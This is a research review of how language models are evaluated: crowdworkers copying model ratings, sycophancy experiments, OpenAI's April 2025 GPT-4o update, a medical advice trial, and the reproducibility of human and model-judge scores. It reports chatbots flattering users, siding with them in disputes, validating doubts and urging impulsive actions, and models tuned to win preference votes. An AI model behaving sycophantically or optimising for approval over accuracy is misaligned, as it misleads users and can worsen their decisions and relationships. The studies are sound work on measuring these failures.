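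New votes can't remove a gain that comes from choosing the version voters like best. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap could be partly luck, but versions can also differ in ways that appeal to voters. LMArena considers it a good thing if the site helps developers identify their best models, and it is, provided voters recognise the best model. If voters prefer a version that sounds more confident but makes the same number of mistakes, repeated testing selects the version that benefits from their blind spot, and new votes from similar people will confirm the choice.

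The release of Llama 4 showed that developers tune models for votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, the operator said Meta should have made clear that its experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the publicly released version to the site. Willison criticised the operator's first reply to Singh and colleagues for not addressing how private testing lets companies pick their best result.

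Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge, not human votes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt to the site's prompts and to a model judge, but not how much it would gain with human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

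In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses people's behaviour as evidence, such as whether they download the finished file or ask the agent to try again. Bold text has less effect on these behaviours, though someone can still download a file with a mistake in it.

### Raters who use language models

Some human raters may be using language models to do their work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Veselovsky and colleagues that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models in a summarising task. That figure may not apply to rating, because a chatbot saves a lot of writing in a summarising task but little effort when a rater only has to click on the better of two short answers. Raters are presumably more tempted to use one when a careful comparison takes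 an hour. The 2023 figure also isn't a safe upper limit, because models have since become far more capable and more widely used.

Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to catch raters who use a language model to make their judgments. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and their crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the workers were paying attention, but a language model could pass the same test, as could an automated participant that completed the whole questionnaire without a person. Software that looks for machine-written prose doesn't help when the response is only a choice between A and B.

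Human raters who secretly copy a language model's answers can make a model judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with genuine raters 65% of the time and with another language model 95% of the time. If a fifth of the panel copies that model, the judge's agreement with the panel rises to 71% (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95). A researcher would then overestimate how often the judge agrees with people.

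Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect copying without knowing the correct answers. The method checks for agreement between raters that a language model's labels can't explain.

1. The researcher has a language model answer some or all of the questions given to the raters.
2. The researcher sorts the questions by the model's answer, for instance putting together all the comparisons in which the model chose A.
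3. Within each group, the researcher measures how often two raters agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question.
4. The rater's score is the average of these differences, with larger groups counting for more.

Suppose the model chose A in 100 comparisons, and two genuine raters each chose A in 70 of them and agreed with each other on 80. Their agreement rate is 0.80. Matching answers from different questions would give about 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The raters evidently noticed something about the individual answers that the model's label doesn't capture. Two raters who copied the model would choose A every time. Their answers would always match, whether to the same question or to different ones, so their score would be zero.

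A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so copied ratings can share some information that the researcher's own set of model labels misses. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On 10,461 comparisons of model outputs, the method had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat. The best of the other methods had a 70% chance, and guessing would give 50%.

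An 85% chance still leaves many individual cases in doubt, and some of the lowest-scoring original raters may have been cheating. This makes the score more useful for judging a whole panel than for refusing to pay one worker. It works best when the researcher uses the same model as the cheats, which is harder to guess now that there are so many. Raters who form an opinion and then adjust it after reading a model's verdict are even harder to detect, and many conscientious people would probably use a chatbot this way.

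Human evaluations can also use models openly. In October 2026, Arena began using a model judge to decide whether an agent's commands had failed, because its earlier rules had misclassified some commands. The resulting score comes from real users' sessions but depends partly on a model's judgments.

### Measuring the overlap

Three kinds of study can show whether people and model judges miss the same errors. The simplest is to plant known errors in answers and have both people and model judges rate the same answers. Wu and Aji used this design with crowdworkers, experts and model judges. Their main finding, based on average ratings, is that some kinds of error are penalized too lightly. To measure overlap, a researcher would instead count the individual errors that both people and model judges missed and compare that count with the number expected if their mistakes were independent.

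Another approach is to have people and model judges search for errors separately, then have people check everything that either group found. *JuICE* did this for cultural errors and comes closest to a direct measurement of shared blind spots. Native speakers overlooked many errors that the model judges found, and no judge tested later caught as many as half of the errors that people had found on their own.

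These results suggest that people and judges often notice different mistakes, so using both would catch considerably more. But the people were looking for mistakes about their own culture, which they knew better than a general crowd would. Mistakes that both groups missed never entered the dataset, so *JuICE* can't reveal blind spots that the two groups share completely.

The copying test from Zhang and colleagues is a measure that needs no list of errors. In one comparison, GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human rater's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. After the researchers accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 labels, the experts' labels shared more with each other, so they had information in common that GPT-4's labels didn't contain.

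That is evidence that people and the model aren't interchangeable, at least for the older models in the study. It doesn't show that the people were right, because they might have shared either useful knowledge or a stronger bias toward longer answers than GPT-4's. Telling these explanations apart requires answers with known errors.

Wen and colleagues showed people outputs from the same model before and after preference training. To test specifically for the training pipeline's blind spots, a researcher could repeat that experiment with sound training, also give every output to a model judge from another company, and include some specialists with enough time to check the facts. If training mostly produced new errors that the ordinary raters, the judge and the specialists all accepted, replacing the judge with an ordinary panel would gain little. If the specialists still caught the errors,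 it would make sense to pay for fewer raters and give them more time.

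## Whether ratings track what users need

Specialists with time to check the facts can catch errors that ordinary raters miss. But an answer with no factual errors can still leave the user worse off. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. She may give her highest rating to a reply that takes her side, even though she would have said beforehand that she wanted an honest opinion. The most helpful reply might be one that gets the sisters talking again.

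Ratings, stated wants and outcomes are separate measurements, and ratings are the easiest to collect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Few studies measure all three, but several compare ratings with one of the other two.

### Agreeable advice

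*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compares people's ratings of advice with its effect on their behaviour towards others. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault. The users had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that agreed with either the poster or the forum users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

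The sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. They also made people more certain that they were right. Participants still rated the quality of these replies about 9% higher in both the first experiment and the live conversations. They were also 13% more inclined to use the same model again.

The live result is hard to interpret because the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A user who had behaved decently would have been right to give the second chatbot a low rating.

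The imagined disputes are better evidence that ratings can favour the worse answer, because the forum's verdict was an independent reason to prefer the critical reply. The researchers chose disputes in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum, but such disputes are not rare. Across 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, 11 models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one, so asking them whether the advice was objective would probably not have exposed the sycophancy.

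Ibrahim and colleagues added a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their experiments, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

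Choosing that assistant may be reasonable, since someone who has had a bad day may want sympathy more than advice. But it fits poorly with what people say they want from AI. In another experiment, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They valued practical information about equally from both, but valued emotional support much more from a person.

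The longest experiment followed 1,364 people over three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal decisions with one of the three assistants, and a control group had none. People with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. People with the sycophantic assistant didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different.

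Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,099 people each discuss a conflict in a single conversation. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral assistant did. This suggests that part of the effect in the *Science* experiments may have come from the critical replies, which could have made people more willing to apologise.

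### Accuracy, expectations and impressions

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer, so Naveed and Fain also tested accuracy. They used hidden instructions to give OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini three personas. An "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. A default version had no such instructions. All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general knowledge test. They then took a test of common misconceptions in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%.

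Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants never saw the objective persona's advantage under pressure and were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. People may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself, in which case a more tactful version could be just as accurate and earn better ratings.

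A second group of 198 people wrote two emails, asked a persona for feedback and revised their drafts. Their writing improved by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the study detected no difference between personas in final quality. After adjusting for the first drafts, the researchers estimated that the objective persona was 0.03 points better than the default (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The upper end of that interval is 60% of the average improvement, so the study could have missed a useful difference.

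Users' ratings also depend on what they expect from a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models. Each participant first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

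Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's impression of the model. They measured impressions on two scales, one for how useful and easy to use the model seemed and one for how intelligent it seemed. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

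| Predictor | Change in perceived usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence about working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically distinguishable from zero. The link with expectations is partly circular, because saying that a model fell short is close to saying that one's opinion of it went down. The researchers reply that they measured the two at different times and on different scales. This objection applies less to the result for confidence, since people were rating their own ability instead of the model's.

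Both studies used model judges to score quality, which weakens their findings about performance. Naveed and Fain did not check their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, against people. Morabito and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores with those of three human raters on a sample of the work. The correlation was 0.30, about the same as the correlation between the raters themselves. It was 0.48 for work produced with Claude models but only 0.18 for work with GPT models.

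Scores this noisy can hide a real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the scores and real quality

If the judge and the raters measure quality equally well and make independent errors, an agreement of 0.30 implies that each one's scores correlate at about 0.55 with real quality (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A true correlation of 0.20 between quality and changing impressions would then appear as 0.11. Averaging the scores from three tasks should have reduced this underestimate, and the judge did give higher scores to work from stronger models. Still, the safest reading is that performance affected impressions less than expectations did, not that it had no effect.

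The participants also knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, so the results apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up ratings than to comparisons that hide the models' names.

### Advice that is sycophantic but useful

An assistant can flatter its users and still leave them better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 people and 30 decisions from economics and related fields, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each participant faced ten decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

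The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82% expected such advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

It brought them closer together. The researchers measured choices in standard deviations and subtracted the chatbot's effect on people leaning towards a lower choice from its effect on those leaning towards a higher one:

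change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without AI, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations, so the chatbot reduced it by about a fifth. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. On the seven tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

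The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of this convergence, so choices were about as far apart as without AI. It also mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often. Participants rated the ordinary, more informative chatbot only 0.07 points more useful on a five-point scale, and were marginally more likely to want to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people seek AI advice where it does them the least good. Participants were more likely to want help with problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. Regular AI users moved further from their initial leaning than occasional users did. One explanation is that regular users expect some flattery and discount it.

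These findings can be reconciled with the earlier ones, because Naveed and Fain also found that extra sycophancy earned no higher ratings than the default. People seem to mark an assistant down for challenging them, but they don't reward much more flattery than current models already provide. If so, a developer that follows ratings has a reason to keep its models agreeable but little reason to make them more so.

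The experiment by Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether people who used the agreeable chatbot did worse than they would have done alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group, but most of their tasks were less personal than a quarrel with a friend. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in politics or conflicts between groups.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is even numbers going up by two. A chatbot gave participants further examples, and after each one they stated their current guess and how confident they were.

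A chatbot that tries to agree with the user will offer something like 8-10-12, which fits both the user's guess (even numbers that go up by two) and the true rule (any even numbers). If the game uses whole numbers from 2 to 20, there are 1,000 sequences of three even numbers, including repeats, but only eight of these go up by two. A user who thinks the example was drawn at random will therefore see it as 125 times more likely under their own rule (1/8 compared with 1/1,000). But if the chatbot chose it to match their guess, it is no evidence for either rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know about this selection will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

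With an unmodified GPT-5.1 as the chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list of even numbers. GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to agree. The comparison is imperfect because more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. There was also no group without a chatbot.

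The crucial difference between the economic decisions and the number game may be what the chatbot could add. It supplied facts and calculations along with its flattery in the economic decisions, but in the number game its choice of examples was the only new evidence. People became more confident in both experiments, so a developer couldn't tell from a user's confidence which kind of help the user had received.

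### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to choose between users' approval and its own testers' doubts before it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI describes several checks on new versions. Standard tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad idea. A small group of users also tried the update while the company monitored their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

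The doubts came from staff who had talked to the model, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose users' measurable approval over these vague doubts.

The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback, which had helped to hide the problem, also helped to expose it. The wider release presumably brought in written complaints and striking examples that thumbs-up totals from a small trial would not have shown.

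OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But long-term satisfaction is still a user rating. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, so waiting would not have revealed a problem.

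The account is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no figures for the ratings or for any harm to users. It is good evidence that a user trial can miss sycophancy, but little evidence of how often this happens.

Newer models are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend after 2024. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it doesn't show whether models have improved in the emotional conversations that worried OpenAI.

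### From a correct answer to a good decision

Even without sycophancy, a well-graded answer may not help if the user asks the wrong question or misunderstands the reply. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

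Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the trial with language models playing the patients.

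| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using the models. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. A grader who saw only the models' own answers would have expected the models to help users a great deal.

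The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, well below their success rate when they had the whole scenario. Participants often left out important details, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions they received. The models typically offered about two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

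Some failures came from the models themselves. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients made the models look more helpful than they were to real people. They also gave little indication of which scenarios people would struggle with, since across scenarios their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's and their success at choosing an action was only weakly related. They were also too consistent: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

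The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used three models that are now more than two years old. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages do not estimate how well people would do with them. But the old models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could not have closed much of the gap. To close it, a newer model would have to get users to report missing symptoms and explain its advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better test scores will bring better results with real users.

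The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone who really had a frightening headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and skip the advice.

### The limits of outcome measures

Outcome studies are slow compared with the pace of new models. Bean and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, about 16 months after they finished collecting data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Even their three-week trial was too short to show whether the small drop in social satisfaction would grow, level off or fade over a year.

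Small effects also require many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The drop in social satisfaction had a d of 0.20, which requires about 390 people per group. An effect half that size would require about 1,570. A developer could run such a trial before a major release, but hardly for each of the many small changes it tests during training.

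Each trial also covers a narrow part of what people use models for. We can learn little about legal advice from ten medical scenarios, or about long reports from two short emails. Most of these studies used participants from the recruitment site Prolific who lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The measured outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people intended to apologise, but didn't follow up to see whether they did.

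An outcome alone doesn't show what went wrong. A participant who chose to stay at home with a dangerous headache may have left out a symptom, received bad advice or ignored good advice. The researchers had to read the conversations to find out, which is another form of grading. Ratings and rubrics can identify the sentence in a response that needs fixing.

More specific rating questions might capture some of what overall preferences miss. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one received higher ratings for emotional support, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ. Still, users can rate advice well only if they can recognise when it is useful, and many in the medical trial could not. A developer could include several rating questions in one outcome trial,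 find which ones predict good decisions, and use those in later, cheaper evaluations. The developer would need to repeat this check as its models changed.

Someone also has to decide which outcome counts as good. The doctors in the medical trial could agree on when to call an ambulance. Willingness to apologise is harder to score, because some people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are in the right.

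## How well human and model evaluations can be repeated

An evaluation should give similar results when someone repeats it. Sometimes a second team can't repeat it because nobody kept the instructions or the outputs that the raters saw. If it can, it may get different scores, though these could still support the same conclusion, for instance that one system is better than another.

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) calls an experiment repeatable if other researchers can run it with the same design, and reproducible if a new run gives the same scores or findings. Agreement among raters within one study doesn't establish either property. Both properties also matter for model judges, because researchers usually validate those judges against human ratings.

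### Missing details and flawed experiments

ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to repeat published human evaluations and find out what makes their results reproducible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the project's early problems in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They started with 177 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2022, then removed those without a new human evaluation and those that would be too expensive to repeat or need specialists such as doctors. Of the 116 that remained, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for another team to repeat the work, and 59 left it unclear how many people had taken part.

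The team then emailed the researchers behind each paper and sent reminders. They received replies about 45 papers (39%) and enough information to continue with 20. Many who replied had since left a graduate position and had not kept the files. After several more rounds of questions, the team had full details for experiments in 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. Some researchers who never replied may still have had their files, so this figure shows what a persistent outsider could obtain.

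Belz and colleagues got a similar result from a random sample of 20 other papers. They looked for the outputs that raters had judged and the form the raters had filled in, and found both for only one paper.

The project chose six experiments to repeat, and five had flaws, including script errors, reporting mistakes and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment selected for the project. Some researchers had loaded outputs from the wrong systems, and others had excluded participants without a set rule.

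Reporting is still poor in more recent work. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the study, such as how the researchers recruited raters. They gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20, but the median was 7. About three quarters of the papers gave the number of raters, and only about half included the guidelines. None had calculated in advance how many ratings the study needed. Papers that used human ratings to validate a model judge were not noticeably better documented.

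### A measure of reproducibility

"Reproduced" and "not reproduced" are crude labels, because two results can be nearly identical or far apart. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, proposed a measure borrowed from the science of physical measurement. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their mean. Belz's version, CV*, corrects it for small samples:

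CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / mean

Here n is the number of runs and s* is an estimate of the standard deviation corrected for small-sample bias. Identical results give a CV* of 0, and higher values mean worse reproducibility. Seven weighings of an ancient neck ring at the British Museum had a CV* of 2.6, even though conservators had cleaned it after the earliest weighings.

Rating scales have to start at zero when calculating CV*, because otherwise the same gap between two runs gives a lower CV* on a scale of 1 to 7 than on a scale of 0 to 6. In one of Belz's examples, shifting the scale down by one raised CV* from 11.0 to 13.2.

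For example, one experiment tested a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. In both the original study and the repeat, five raters scored the readability of the system's output from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat.

1. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. The ordinary standard deviation is 0.608. With two runs, removing the bias means dividing by 0.798, so s* is 0.762.
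3. CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 26.1.

With two runs, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is very nearly the gap between the runs as a percentage of their mean (0.86 / 3.28 = 26.2%).

The second panel also gave lower scores to the other two sources, human writers and an older system. The scores changed considerably, but the three sources stayed in the same order, so the conclusion did not change.

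Belz recommends at least three runs, because two give a poor estimate of how much results would vary. CV* also depends on how researchers express a result. In another experiment, raters found errors in 16% of one system's scientific definitions the first time and 57% the second, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported the share without errors (84% and 43%), the same ratings would have given a CV* of 64. CV* comparisons are therefore safest between experiments that use similar kinds of score.

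### The ReproNLP results

ReproNLP was a yearly exercise in which laboratories repeated published evaluations under common rules. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report eight repeats of six experiments from what was probably the exercise's last edition. They call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor.

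| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions about stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
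| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Half of the experiments produced the same ranking every time. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the system that came first in the original study came last in the repeat. These experiments were better documented than most because the original researchers had supplied detailed information. A typical published evaluation might therefore be less reproducible.

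Of the 26 experiments that laboratories repeated from 2023 to 2025, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. Results were generally more reproducible with larger panels, and CV* was below 23 in all but one of the experiments with seven or more raters. Comparing outputs gave more stable results than scoring them singly, with an average CV* of 16 compared with 23. The two worst results came from experiments in which raters counted things, such as repetitions or contradicted facts.

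These patterns come from a small collection, and the features often occur together. For example, several of the large panels answered simple questions with two or three possible answers, so it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed.

### One repeat in detail

Even a well-documented experiment can be hard to repeat. In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) repeated the evaluation of a program that looks for errors in machine translation. The program highlights English words that the German translation appears to leave out, and German words that appear to have no basis in the original. Two people then check whether each highlighted passage is an error.

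The original researchers had published their code, data and instructions. But they had customised a free annotation tool, and by the time of the repeat some of the software it relied on was no longer available. Plátek and colleagues couldn't get the tool working until the original team sent them a saved copy of the whole system. They also found that when a sentence had several highlighted passages, the script that calculated the results kept only the last one. Fixing this bug added less than 4% to the data and hardly changed the results.

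Two German-speaking students then checked about 700 examples each, as the original pair had done. For additions, 2.3% of the highlighted passages were real errors in the original study and 2.0% in the repeat. For omissions, the figure fell from 36.3% to 14.2%, which gives a CV* of about 87. (Plátek and colleagues list 19.56, but that is the standard deviation.) Both studies still concluded that the program was better at finding omissions than additions.

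Much of the gap seems to come from how the raters treated trivial omissions. The original raters marked 107 translations as wrong for leaving out something obvious or redundant, while the new raters marked only 7 wrong for this reason. The new raters much more often called such a translation correct and explained that only trivial information was missing (103 times, compared with 25). The instructions apparently allowed both interpretations.

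Kappa was 0.53 between the two original raters and 0.60 between the two new ones. Each pair was fairly consistent, but the pairs used different thresholds, and this difference could not be seen from the agreement within each pair.

### When the model judge changes

Most of the obstacles that stopped ReproHum don't apply to a model judge with a published prompt, unless the company behind it replaces the model.

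Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect on the grading of student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Each model scored each essay at least three times, except one that became unavailable partway through. The main measure was severity, a model's tendency to give lower scores than a human reference.

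The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how the average score for the Portuguese essays, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, changed from the older model to the newer one in each pair.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
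| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would plausibly produce, even after a correction for testing several pairs. Some raised scores and others lowered them, so users couldn't assume that newer judges are stricter. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower a school's average score by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if its students wrote as well as before.

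A developer would make the same mistake by grading this year's model with a new judge and comparing the result with the published score of last year's model. Grading both models with the same judge would avoid it. Subtracting a fixed number of points from one set of scores might not be enough, because a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli found that judges were relatively harsher on the better essays in two of the four sets of English essays.

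Agreement with people also changed detectably in four of the five pairs, though Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change severity but not agreement. Researchers who monitor agreement may therefore notice a change, but agreement alone doesn't show whether scores went up or down.

All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts may come from how the platform ran the models. The sizes of the shifts may also differ for the newer models that have since replaced these versions, and for grading tasks that don't involve student essays.

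### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and retired models

The same judge can also give different scores when asked twice. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli's audit used a temperature of 0.7, a common choice, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the Portuguese scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in severity between judges. Lowering the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, but moved average scores by no more than 9 points.

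One or two runs per essay were enough for every LLM judge to reach a standard level of consistency, but more runs would not make a harsh judge less harsh. The human raters differed much less in severity. On the English essays, severity varied among the LLM judges 8 to 15 times as much as would be expected from the gap between two trained raters.

Rewording the rubric sometimes changed which judges were strictest. About 95% of pairs of judges stayed in the same order of severity with a paraphrased Portuguese rubric, but only about 78% did with a paraphrased English one. A researcher who paraphrases a rubric may therefore get noticeably different scores.

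Sunkavalli had each judge score the same 12 essays at several points during the study to detect unannounced changes. A retired model can't be run again at all. Between the Portuguese and English stages, the provider classed Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access, so it has no English results. Its saved scores are still useful, but nobody without access to the model can check them or use the same judge on new essays.

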